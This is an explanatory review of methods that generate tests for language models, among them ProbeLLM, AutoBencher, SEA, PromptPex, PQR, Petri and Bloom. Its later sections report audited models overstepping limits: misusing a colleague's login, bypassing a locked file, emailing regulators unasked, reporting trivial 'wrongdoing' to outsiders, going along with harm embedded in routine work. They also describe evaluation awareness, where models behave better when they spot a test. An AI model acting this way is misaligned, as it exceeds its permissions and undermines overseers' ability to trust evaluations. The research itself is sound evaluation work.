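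The program now applies the formula inside the Micro tree. Suppose the tree has five starting nodes. The leap-year node has one child, the question reworded as "two weeks after", and the target failed it, so the node scores 1 + √(ln 6/1), or about 2.34. Another node has one failure in two tests and scores 1.45. The other three each have no failures in one test and score 1.34. ProbeLLM picks the leap-year node. If that node already had the maximum number of children, the program would move to its best-scoring child and repeat the comparison there. It has fewer than the maximum, so the generator writes the 2028 question, and the target answers 7 March.

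That is another failure, so ProbeLLM adds one visit and one failure to every node on the path, including Micro, which now has 3 failures in 7 tests and a score of 1.09. Macro's score rises to 0.97 because the total number of tests is now 21. Micro therefore gets the next test too. If the target had answered correctly, Micro's score would have fallen to about 0.95 and Macro would have gotten the next test. The loop continues until it reaches a fixed number of tests or failures.

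In a short search, the bonus strongly affects how the tests are divided. If the target consistently failed 60% of Macro tests and 50% of Micro tests, the formula with β at 1.414 would give Macro roughly 61 of 100 tests and Micro 39. A ten-point difference in failure rate therefore shifts the budget only modestly, which is sensible when each rate comes from a few dozen tests.

Within the Macro tree, the formula may not guide the search at all. According to the documentation's outline of the code, the Macro generator receives the five examples from across the search, but not the question in the node that the formula selected. The program uses the selected node only as context when it later looks for an answer. If the program works as outlined, a Macro node's children may be unrelated to its topic, so their failures are poor evidence about whether the model is weak on that topic. The formula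 is more likely to guide the search in Micro, where each new question is a variation on the selected node.

### The cost of 100 tests

In the experiments, each target model had a budget of 100 tests per benchmark, or 500 across the five benchmarks. This budget excludes the seeds that ProbeLLM runs at the start, because the published algorithm starts counting tests only after it has its first failures.

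With GPT-5.2 as the generator, tests averaged between about 2,850 and 5,700 tokens, the word fragments by which model providers charge. The cheapest, at $0.048 each, were Micro tests from seeds in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a described situation. The most expensive were Micro tests from MMLU seeds, at $0.097 each, so all 500 tests of one target cost less than $50.

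Generating and judging the tests uses most of the tokens. For Macro tests from MMLU seeds, the target model's input and output made up about a quarter of the tokens. The tools that wrote the question and found its answer used 44%, and the judge used most of the rest. Running a static benchmark requires no question writing, because its questions were written once for all later users.

Each confirmed weakness costs more than a single test. If the target fails half the tests, each failure costs twice as much as a test. The published figures also exclude the later steps that group and describe failures, and the time of anyone who checks the results. Still, at these prices a developer could afford to repeat the whole search after each update to a model.

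### From failures to failure modes

At the end of a search, ProbeLLM may have several hundred failures, many of them nearly identical. It then tries to group them by the kind of mistake the target made.

ProbeLLM groups failures by both question and error, because grouping the questions alone would mostly sort them by subject. Suppose the target also gives the wrong weekday for 20 February 2024. That question looks much like the leap-year seed, but the mistake may have nothing to do with leap years. ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 compare each response with the reference answer and describe the error, for instance "the response leaves out 29 February". It then joins this description to the question and computes an embedding of the combined text.

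A clustering program, HDBSCAN, then finds groups of embeddings that lie close together. It determines the number of groups itself and leaves isolated points ungrouped as noise. The leap-year seed and its 2028 variant would probably land in one group, along with a question about the number of days from 1 January to 1 April 2024, which the target answered with 90 instead of 91. Subject matter still affects the grouping because the question remains part of the text. If the target also left out 29 February when calculating interest on a loan, that failure could end up among the finance questions, and a developer would count the same failure mode twice.

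The grouping also depends on HDBSCAN's settings, such as the minimum group size. Huang and colleagues tried a range of settings on four target models. Pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one setting were, on average, grouped together under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target. They consider this stable, but at the lower end, a pair grouped together under one setting has only slightly better than an even chance of being grouped together under another.

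In the last step, a language model writes a description of each group. If the group is small, the model reads every failure. If it is larger, the model reads a few failures from the centre, typically three, and some from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. In the leap-year group, an edge case might be "How many hours were there in February 2024?", which the target answered with 672 instead of 696. It might be paired with the same question about February 2023, for which 672 is correct.

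Without the second question, the model could reasonably write that the target is bad at calendar arithmetic. The pair shows that the target handles an ordinary February well, which supports a narrower description that a developer can act on, namely that it leaves out the extra day in leap years. ProbeLLM looks for the partner among tests it has already run, so this contrast is available only if the search happened to include the question about 2023. If the closest success is the question about the Danube, the comparison is useless.

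The descriptions also tend to include a cause, which deserves more caution. The explanation for the library-database failures, that the target copies familiar templates, is a plausible guess from reading the responses. Nobody examined the target's internal workings to confirm it. Another published description, about arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, combines a small slip that spreads through later steps with a self-check that contradicts the target's earlier working. Those could be separate weaknesses that a developer might have to repair separately.

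### What the mathematics proves

Huang and colleagues support the search with two theorems. One concerns Micro, and is meant to show that testing around a single failure will reveal the failure mode it belongs to. If each nearby question has at least a probability p of causing a failure, then n independent questions will produce at least one more failure with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

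With p = 0.3 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The derivation is correct, but a second failure near the first does not establish a pattern with a common cause. A target model that failed 30% of all difficult questions at random, with no failure mode, would produce a second failure just as often.

For the theorem, Huang and colleagues define a failure mode as a region of similar questions in which the average failure rate exceeds some threshold. Estimating that rate takes more evidence than finding one more failure. If the target fails two of five nearby questions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%.

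The theorem also assumes that failures cluster, meaning that every failure has a neighbourhood in which further failures are reasonably likely. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on systematic errors to support this. The assumption is reasonable for the leap-year question but false for a failure caused by a wrong reference answer or a chance slip. A wrong reference answer can still produce an apparent cluster, because if the seed's rewordings keep that answer, the target is marked as failing each time it answers correctly.

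The results are also probably not independent, because one generator writes all the variants from the same question, often with small changes. In the extreme case, the target passes all five or fails all five, and the chance of another failure is 30%, the same as with a single question.

The other theorem concerns the selection formula, which comes from research on the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to learn which is best while playing. The usual measure of performance is regret, the difference between what the gambler won and what the best machine would have paid on average. In ProbeLLM's version, the machines are areas to search and a payout is a failure. If the weakest area has a failure rate of 80% and the areas chosen over 100 tests average 60%, the regret is 20 failures. Huang and colleagues argue that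 regret per test approaches zero as the number of tests grows, so in the long run the search finds failures at about the same rate as if it had tested only the weakest area.

The argument builds on a bound by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. After n tests, the expected number that went to an inferior option is at most

8 ln n/Δ² + 1 + π²/3,

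where Δ is the difference between its failure rate and that of the best option. For n = 100 and Δ = 0.3, the bound is about 414 tests, more than the search runs in total. It drops below 100 only if Δ is greater than about 0.62, as when one area has a failure rate of 90% and another less than 28%. The guarantee is for very long searches, and at the budget that Huang and colleagues used it usually promises nothing.

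Its assumptions also fit ProbeLLM poorly. *Multi-armed Bandits* (Ganesh, 2019) sets them out for the simple case in which each play either pays or doesn't. Every machine has a fixed probability of paying, each play is independent of the others, and the machines don't affect one another. In ProbeLLM, the options change during the search. Macro is instructed to avoid topics it has already covered, so each Macro test changes what the next one will be about. Micro can run out of distinct variations on a question, and new nodes keep appearing.

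To extend the result from a row of options to a tree, Huang and colleagues rely on *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), in which Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that their tree-search algorithm, UCT, finds the right choices with enough samples in certain formal decision problems, such as those with a fixed number of steps. The number of samples needed can be very large. Coquelin and Munos found in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) that even a modified version of UCT can have regret that grows as an exponential of an exponential of the tree's depth. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but assert, without deriving it, that Micro's extra tests and the checked answers make the estimated failure rates stable enough for the better bound to hold. Checking answers should reduce false failures, but it doesn't make the tests independent or keep the failure rates fixed.

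Another difficulty with regret as a goal is that a search with no regret would put nearly all of its tests into the one area where the target fails most, whereas a developer usually wants to find many different weaknesses. Huang and colleagues' stated objective reflects this by counting failures in each mode only up to a cap, m. With a cap of 5, a search that finds 18 failures in one mode scores 5, while one that finds 12, 4 and 2 failures in three modes scores 5 + 4 + 2 = 11. The selection formula treats the two searches as equally good, because it counts all 18 failures in both and ProbeLLM doesn't identify modes until the search is over. Any variety has to come from the bonus for nodes with few visits and from Macro's instruction to change the subject. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this capped objective is hard to optimise directly and use it as a guide to the design.

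So only experiments can show whether the selection formula helps, and these leave its contribution unclear. The failure rate rose with search depth on four of the five benchmarks. This could be because the formula steers the search towards weak areas, or because the generator makes questions harder each time it builds on an earlier one. Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a search's failure rate and how it divided tests between Macro and Micro. They take this as support for adjusting the division during the search, but they would see the same result if the division made little difference.

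A direct check would keep the seeds, generator, tools and judge the same and choose each node at random. Huang and colleagues don't report such a run. They compare ProbeLLM with AutoDetect and with PAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to attack a model, but both also differ from ProbeLLM in how they write and check questions. At the published prices, running 100 tests with randomly chosen nodes on one target and one benchmark would cost less than $10.

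## What can replace a benchmark as the starting point, and how does a user's prompt become a test?

ProbeLLM skips any seed without a reference answer, and most requests to a language model have none. Suppose a tenant pastes in a twelve-page lease and writes, "Summarise this in under 200 words. I might need to leave early." Many summaries would be acceptable, so no answer key could list the right one. Other programs begin with a topic, an encyclopedia, a developer's instructions or a description of some behaviour. This choice affects scoring as well as subject matter, because a program can check a response against the facts in an encyclopedia but can use a description of a behaviour only as a standard for judging it.

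### Topics and encyclopedias

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) starts from a subject, such as history, and a set of goals for the finished test set. GPT-4 proposes five narrower topics, such as important events in World War II. The program drops any topic whose Wikipedia page has had fewer than 500,000 views, as a rough guard against trivia. For each remaining topic, GPT-4 uses relevant Wikipedia articles to write 50 questions with answers that the articles support. The model being tested answers without the articles. GPT-4 then uses that model's accuracy on each topic to propose five more topics that should be harder. The process runs for eight rounds in all.

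The generator has the articles and the target doesn't, so the generator can write questions that it couldn't have answered without them. In mathematics, the generator's advantage is that it can compute its answers in Python, as ProbeLLM's does, while the target has to work without it.

At the end, AutoBencher picks the topic with the highest value of

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation.

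Difficulty is the best model's error rate. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, so accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give about 6.7 points. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies on the topic and the accuracies that existing benchmarks would predict. It is high when the models rank differently on the topic than those benchmarks would predict. Gemini Pro, for example, ranked 6th on average on existing economics questions but 16th on Fordism, the mass-production system named after Henry Ford.

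The generated sets were 22% harder than human-made benchmarks and reduced the rank correlation by 27%. Li and colleagues also ran AutoBencher without giving GPT-4 the accuracies, which shows how much adaptive search contributes. On history questions, the best model's error rate was 10% on the human-made set, 26% on the set generated without the accuracies and 44% on the set generated with them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better on the same questions, but the comparison between the two versions of AutoBencher is still informative.

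Crowd workers judged about 5% of the reference answers to be wrong. A separate problem is that some questions have several good answers. One asks for the major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production, and its reference answer is that factories needed fewer workers. A model that answered "cheaper, standardised goods" could be marked wrong, so a search for topics with low accuracy will tend to favour those with many such questions.

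Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, fix the source of facts and let their program, SEA, choose among them. SEA draws on 28.8 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia, starting with 40 from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes and rephrases multiple-choice questions until each paragraph has 25. If the target model gets more than half of them wrong, SEA looks for paragraphs with similar meaning and draws the next 40 from those. It stops following a chain of related paragraphs when the target's average error rate on them is below 50%. After 20 rounds, the target has answered 20,000 questions.

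The search depends on gaps in a model's knowledge being close together, and they seem to be. When Song and colleagues picked paragraphs at random instead, the overall error rate barely rose from round to round.

SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents tasks from its own knowledge. But this ratio is hard to interpret because it counts paragraphs for SEA and whole failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery. SEA also found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, with average error rates of 0.38 for SEA and 0.30 for AutoBencher. This is a fair comparison of how many errors each finds because both programs wrote the same number of questions, although AutoBencher also looks for topics that change how the models rank, which SEA doesn't attempt.

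Five students checked 1,000 of SEA's questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer correct. But the target model has to answer without seeing those paragraphs. A question such as "In which year did the club move to its new ground?" would pass the students' check, even though no model could answer it without knowing which club it refers to.

### Instructions and products

Many companies build a prompt into their software and apply the same instructions to new input each time. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from such a prompt alone. In its running example, the prompt supplies a sentence and one of its words, and the model must return only a tag for the word's part of speech, such as CD for a cardinal number.

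GPT-5 first describes what counts as valid input, here a sentence and a single word from it. It then lists rules that every output must follow, such as that the output contains only the tag. For each rule it also writes the opposite, such as that the output gives the tag together with its full name. The program generates tests from both lists, using the opposites to produce inputs that could lead a model to break the rules. For example, given a sentence containing "play", which can be a noun or a verb, a model might return two tags when the prompt allows only one. Another model, o4-mini, then checks whether each output complies with the prompt.

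Sharma and colleagues tried this on 22 prompts and four models. Every model produced more rule-breaking outputs on PromptPex's tests than on tests that GPT-5 wrote from a single, carefully worded request, and the most on tests from opposite rules. They ran each test only once per model, so differences on any one prompt could be due to chance.

On average, a judge could trace 89% of the rules back to the prompt. The others are also useful, because they tend to fill gaps the developer left. For example, one prompt sorts news articles into categories but has no instruction for an article that fits two. A developer could find that gap by reading the rules, before running any tests.

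The judge receives the prompt and the output but not the input. Sharma and colleagues have no correct outputs to compare with, and they state that they check whether an output complies with the prompt, not whether it is correct. A model that tagged every word as a cardinal number could pass all of these tests.

*PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from product information and a shopping assistant, and tries to write questions that real shoppers might ask. It uses two loops. One rewrites the questions with typing errors, different wording or an imagined customer's tone, and keeps the versions that get the least helpful answers. The other rewrites the instructions to the question writer, using notes on what has made the assistant fail, what it handles well, which criteria the questions have neglected and what sounds unnatural.

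For one television, the first question was how many audio inputs it has. The instruction loop moved towards short questions about two things, and the rewriting loop added errors, producing "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant gave the number of inputs and ignored the connector. It may well struggle with two-part questions, but this one's grammar is so garbled that a human shop assistant might also have missed the second part.

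When GPT-5-mini wrote the questions, 56% of PQR's questions got unhelpful answers, compared with 32% to 46% for four earlier methods. Domain experts rated the realism of PQR's questions at 2.50 out of 3, the highest of the generated sets, compared with 2.69 for real shoppers' questions. Lu and colleagues tested an assistant they had built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a catalogue of 100 products, rather than a live service. They checked the helpfulness judge against experts on 30 samples and found a correlation of 0.75. With so few samples, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Their main results also omit the unhelpfulness rate for real shoppers' questions, which would have made the 56% much easier to interpret.

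### Scenarios and behaviours

Some failures can't appear in an answer to one question. To test whether a model would leak a confidential file, an evaluator needs a file, a reason to leak it and a tool for sending it. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to build such situations from short written instructions. An auditor model plans the scenario, writes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) for the model being tested, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for several kinds of behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, so that researchers can find and read the most worrying transcripts.

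In one set of audits, the target model worked for a fictional company on a routine task, such as summarising documents, and the files contained deeply buried evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models were much less likely to report the company to outsiders when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less likely when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed offence was putting sugar in candy, a behaviour that a one-line question about whistleblowing would be unlikely to uncover.

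*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour across many scenarios, whereas Petri looks for many behaviours in one scenario. Bloom starts with a written description of the behaviour, such as "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical beliefs instead of grounding the conversation in reality. It then goes through four stages.

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes an account of what the behaviour is and how it comes about.
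2. Ideation: it invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user, a system prompt and a note on how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: it plays out each scenario with the target, acting as the user and supplying the results of any tools.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Like ProbeLLM's error rates, it is measured on invented cases and does not estimate prevalence.

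Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models with their labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.86. This statistic compares only the order of the scores, and is 1 when the two rankings are identical. A judge that scored everything two points too high could still have a correlation near 1 while greatly inflating the share of transcripts scored above 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, middle and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels on low and high scores. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably favours Opus 4.1 over the other judges.

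They also secretly instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects, and Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the ordinary model. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong, deliberate habits, though habits that arise by accident in training may be weaker.

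| Program | What the seed fixes | What the program chooses | What decides a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | A subject and goals for the test set | Topics and questions | An answer from Wikipedia or Python |
| SEA | A body of facts | Which paragraphs to test | The answer in the paragraph |
| PromptPex | A task and its instructions | Inputs for the task | A judge's reading of the instructions |
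| PQR | Products and a standard of helpfulness | Shoppers' questions | A judge's score for helpfulness |
| Petri | A situation | The conversation and tool results | A judge's scores for many behaviours |
| Bloom | A behaviour | Situations and conversations | A judge's score for that behaviour |

From AutoBencher to Bloom, the programs can test a wider range of behaviour, and their scores increasingly depend on a judge's opinion rather than on facts. Gupta and colleagues warn against using Bloom to check whether a mathematical solution is right or code works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

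### Four ways to score the tenant's summary

The tenant's lease runs for twelve months from 1 September, at £900 a month. Under clause 14, the tenant can give two months' notice after six months, but clause 22, near the end, sets a fee of one month's rent for anyone who leaves early. The target model writes a clear 150-word summary that covers the rent, the term and the notice period but leaves out the fee, which is a serious omission for this tenant.

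A generator could derive a question with a checkable answer from the lease, as AutoBencher and SEA do from Wikipedia. The question might ask how much the tenant would pay in rent and fees if they left as early as the lease allows. The tenant can give notice at the end of February and leave at the end of April, so the answer is eight months' rent plus the fee, or £8,100. A wrong answer would show that the model had missed a clause or failed to combine two of them. But a model could get this right and still omit the fee from its summary, because the question mentions fees. The tenant mainly wanted help working out what matters in twelve pages of legal text, and the derived question doesn't test that.

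PromptPex extracts rules from the prompt that the output must obey. The tenant's message contains two: the summary must have fewer than 200 words, and it must cover leaving early. PromptPex would then write other leases to go with the same message, perhaps one with so many unusual clauses that it is hard to summarize briefly. These tests can show that a model ignores instructions, and checking the word count doesn't require a judge. But the summary that omits the fee still passes because it obeys both rules, and a summary with the wrong rent also passes if the judge doesn't receive the lease.

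Sharma and colleagues also tried to turn their rules into ordinary code that could score outputs without a judge. They found that this fails for open-ended tasks such as rewriting a paragraph, where code can check only crude substitutes for quality, such as whether the output contains new numbers. Applied to the lease, that check would catch an invented £500 fee, but it would also reject a summary that helpfully worked out the £8,100 total.

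Scoring against a written rubric lets the evaluator keep the tenant's request unchanged. The judge reads the lease, the request and the summary, then applies the rubric's criteria. A general criterion, such as whether the summary would help someone who may leave early, works for many requests, but the judge must find clause 22 itself and may overlook it, as the target did. With a specific criterion, that the summary must state the fee of one month's rent, the judge would almost certainly catch the omission. But somebody has to read the lease closely to write that criterion, and a full list of such criteria is close to a reference answer. The judge doesn't score anything the rubric leaves out, such as a clause about the deposit.

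Bloom uses a description of a behaviour as the rubric and invents new requests to go with it. A researcher who noticed the tenant's problem could describe the behaviour as leaving out a cost that matters to a decision the user has mentioned. Bloom might then create users with phone contracts, gym memberships and loans. Their conversations would help to show whether the model often leaves out such costs, but the test would no longer include the tenant's own lease.

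It is also possible to compare the model's answers to inputs that should agree, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with an airline complaint. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys its use with language models. The tester takes an input x₁, changes it in a controlled way to get x₂, and states in advance how the two outputs should compare:

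if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) holds, then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)) should hold.

Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, such as "the same lease with its clauses in a different order", and Rₒ is the expected relation between the outputs, such as "both summaries give the same terms". *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) adds that both versions should use the same instruction, because otherwise the outputs are not comparable. The tester would therefore keep the tenant's message and change only the lease.

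Suppose the tester moves clause 22 to the first page. If the fee now appears in the summary, the model's coverage of a clause depends on the clause's position, which is a weakness. If neither summary mentions the fee, they match and the model passes. A better test for this omission is to raise the fee from one month's rent to two and require the summary to change accordingly. A summary that omits the fee will stay the same and fail.

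Models also vary from one run to the next. If a model mentions the fee in 70% of its summaries of the same lease, two summaries will disagree about it 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the lease hasn't changed. The tester therefore needs several runs of each version. Free text also still requires a judge to decide whether two differently worded summaries agree, though the judge's job is easier.

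*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) applies 36 such relations automatically. It tests GPT-4 and two other older models on texts from four benchmarks without using the human-labelled answers, so the method could work just as well on unlabelled texts, including stored user requests.

| Way of scoring | Test built from the lease | What it can detect | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable question | Work out the lowest cost of leaving early | Missed clauses and wrong calculations | The choice of what to put in a summary |
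| Extracted rules | Fewer than 200 words, and covers leaving early | Ignored instructions | Whether the summary is true to the lease |
| Written rubric | Must state the notice period and the fee | Omissions and errors that the rubric covers | Every quality that the rubric leaves out |
| Comparison of answers | Double the fee and compare the summaries | Details the model ignores, and unstable answers | Errors that are the same in both versions |

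Only the specific criterion and the doubled fee can reliably expose the missing fee. Both require a person or program to have already recognised that the fee matters to this tenant. A generator could read the lease and propose such tests before it receives any summary, but it could overlook the fee just as the target did. Using a generator from a different developer may reduce that risk, since the two models are less likely to overlook the same things.

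### How far the seed limits what a program finds

Song and colleagues acknowledge that SEA's results depend on its 40 initial paragraphs. The program moves from each error to similar text, so it can miss a weak area far from all of those paragraphs. Seeds that describe a situation or behaviour influence the results at least as much.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three models for actions that go beyond what the user asked for. They cut 100 recorded coding sessions partway through and had an auditor model continue each one according to one of three scenario instructions. In one scenario, the tested model's login fails and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. In another, a file that the model needs to edit is locked. In the third, the user asks questions without requesting any change. The behaviour appeared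 in 1% to 94% of sessions across scenarios and models, and the order of magnitude depended mostly on the scenario.

The three models also ranked differently in each scenario. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused the colleague's login most often, GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed the locked file, and Kimi K3 most often treated questions as orders. An evaluator who used only one of these seeds would have identified a different model as the overeager one depending on the seed.

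The model that expands the seed also affects the results. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for Bloom, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4's more often had a Democratic slant. In another test, the target had instructions to grow more excitable during a conversation. It scored only about 1 point above an ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points above when other models did. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the full seed configuration with any Bloom result, which is sensible given differences this large.

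Writing more seeds is a simple way to widen a search. Anthropic considered Petri's first 111 seeds too few to explore many unusual situations. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, including some about collusion between models and private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. It recommends drawing ideas both from real incidents and from behaviour that only future models might show. It also recommends trying draft seeds on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, and rewriting the seeds after reading the transcripts. But people still have to imagine each kind of situation before Petri can explore it.

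Adding seeds also changes the scores. Suppose 20 of the original 111 seeds give a model an incentive to deceive its user, and it does so in half of them. It deceives in 10 of 111 audits, or 9%. If none of the 70 new seeds includes that incentive, the rate falls to 10 in 181, or 5.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore treats Petri's scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds.

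### Making seeds more realistic

A model that recognises an artificial scenario as a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. To reduce it in *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds with more concrete background, so that the auditor has less to invent, and moved opportunities for misconduct to later, less obvious points. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the message is implausible. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced spoken signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%.

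Some of the artificiality has to stay. For example, a seed that tests for abuse of authority must give the model an unusual degree of authority, even though that can make the model suspicious. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought this was more likely because the models had missed or ignored the less conspicuous opportunities than because their behaviour had improved.

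Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use the target model as a critic. Before each move, the auditor drafts four versions. A second copy of the target criticises each draft twice for anything that looks like a test, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. To measure the result, they show the target one audit and one real conversation and ask which is more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time. The share of times it picked the audit rose from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5, so the audits became more realistic but remained easy to recognise.

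The audits also drifted away from their seeds, most of all when GPT-5.5 was the critic. Its criticism took the purpose of the audit into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, so the auditor often made the conversation more natural by dropping the situation it was supposed to create. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used Opus 4.8 as the critic instead, the audits returned to their seeds.

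Another option is to start from real material. Ahlqvist and colleagues also placed the target inside the software that developers use with it, such as Claude Code, with its usual system prompt and tools. In coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%. Anthropic describes this technique, called Dish, as an add-on to Petri 3.0, which came out in May 2026 as Anthropic handed the project to a nonprofit, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 built-in seeds, and users can write their own.

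Lim and Neo started from recorded coding sessions, which worked better still. Their judge preferred the continued sessions to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original recordings and 29% for scenarios that Petri built from scratch on the same three themes. These percentages come from a different judge than those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, so the two sets are not comparable. The recording supplies a believable project and user, and the auditor has to keep the session believable for at most three exchanges. Longer scenarios may be harder to sustain.

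More realistic audits can also reveal different failures. In the original Petri audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the realistic versions lacked the blunt orders and documented crimes that had prompted those steps, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved more worryingly in the realistic versions. It had refused when a harmful purpose was stated openly in the original audits, but it often went along when the same harm was part of routine work, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning.

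## Do generated tests find real failures that benchmarks miss?

Target models get many generated questions wrong. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM's full budget of 500 tests on each of 12 models. Error rates for each model and benchmark ranged from 31% to 90%, with the highest for Llama 3.1 8B on questions derived from MBPP's programming tasks. But the reference answers came from another model, so some of these failures may not be real. A developer also needs to know whether the benchmarks would have exposed the same weaknesses.

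### More groups of failures than the benchmarks produce

For four of the models, Huang and colleagues also grouped the failures on the existing benchmarks into candidate failure modes and compared these with ProbeLLM's.

| Target model | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
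| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM's failures form more groups than the benchmark failures do, even though the totals are nearly the same (239 and 241). Smaller groups are probably more useful to a developer, since 60 errors in one group are unlikely to have a single cause.

Huang and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and grouped them. Few groups contained failures from both, and many contained only ProbeLLM's. This suggests that ProbeLLM finds different weaknesses, but writing style could partly explain the difference. The embeddings include the text of the question, and GPT-5.2 words its questions differently from those in MMLU. Two questions that expose the same mistake could land in different groups because one is a short exam item and the other a long problem. Having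 GPT-5.2 reword the benchmark questions before mixing them would have tested this, but Huang and colleagues don't report doing so.

A separate set of runs on successive models, with seeds from four of the benchmarks, gives better evidence that most of the failures are real. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75% of its tests wrong, GPT-4o mini 63%, GPT-4.1 36% and GPT-5.2 29%. Each model got its own questions, so these rates are not strictly comparable. Still, if most failures came from faulty tests, the strong models would have had high error rates too. The rates also seem fairly repeatable, because GPT-4o mini averaged a 66% error rate on the same four benchmarks in the main experiments.

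The number of failure groups fell from 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 5 for GPT-5.2, and Huang and colleagues conclude that newer models have eliminated whole categories of error. The counts are too unstable to support this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions, ProbeLLM found 10 groups for GPT-5.2 instead of 5. Among four Mistral models, the error rate fell from 81% to 57%, but the oldest and newest both had 16 groups. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.86 between error rate and number of groups, but having more failures to group could explain much of it.

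GPT-5.2's remaining failures were often in specialised subjects. One group was about a topic few users will ask about, hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy (a technique for studying unpaired electrons).

All of these runs started from benchmark items, so Huang and colleagues' claim that any user's prompts can replace them remains untested. The newest model in the experiments is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the experiments don't show how well ProbeLLM works on later models.

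### How much does the search contribute?

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.2 writing the questions for both. Across the five benchmarks, Llama got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, and 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's. The gap was widest on MBPP seeds, where it got 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong and 46% of AutoDetect's.

Huang and colleagues ran a shortened version of AutoDetect. In the original, Cheng and colleagues wrote five questions for each topic and then searched for ten more steps, and the target's average score fell as the search went on. The shortened version ran for at most three rounds, and the first consisted of benchmark questions. AutoDetect therefore had at most two rounds to adapt, while ProbeLLM had 100 tests per benchmark and started only from questions the target had already failed.

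The shorter search may not explain the whole gap. In the original experiments, Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size as the target, failed 41.9% of AutoDetect's coding tests, close to the 46% in the comparison. But the 41.9% includes the opening questions, which tend to be easier. The older Llama 2 7B failed 74.8% of the coding tests with the opening questions included and 92.4% without them. A full ten-step search on Llama 3.1 8B might therefore have produced a failure rate considerably above 46%.

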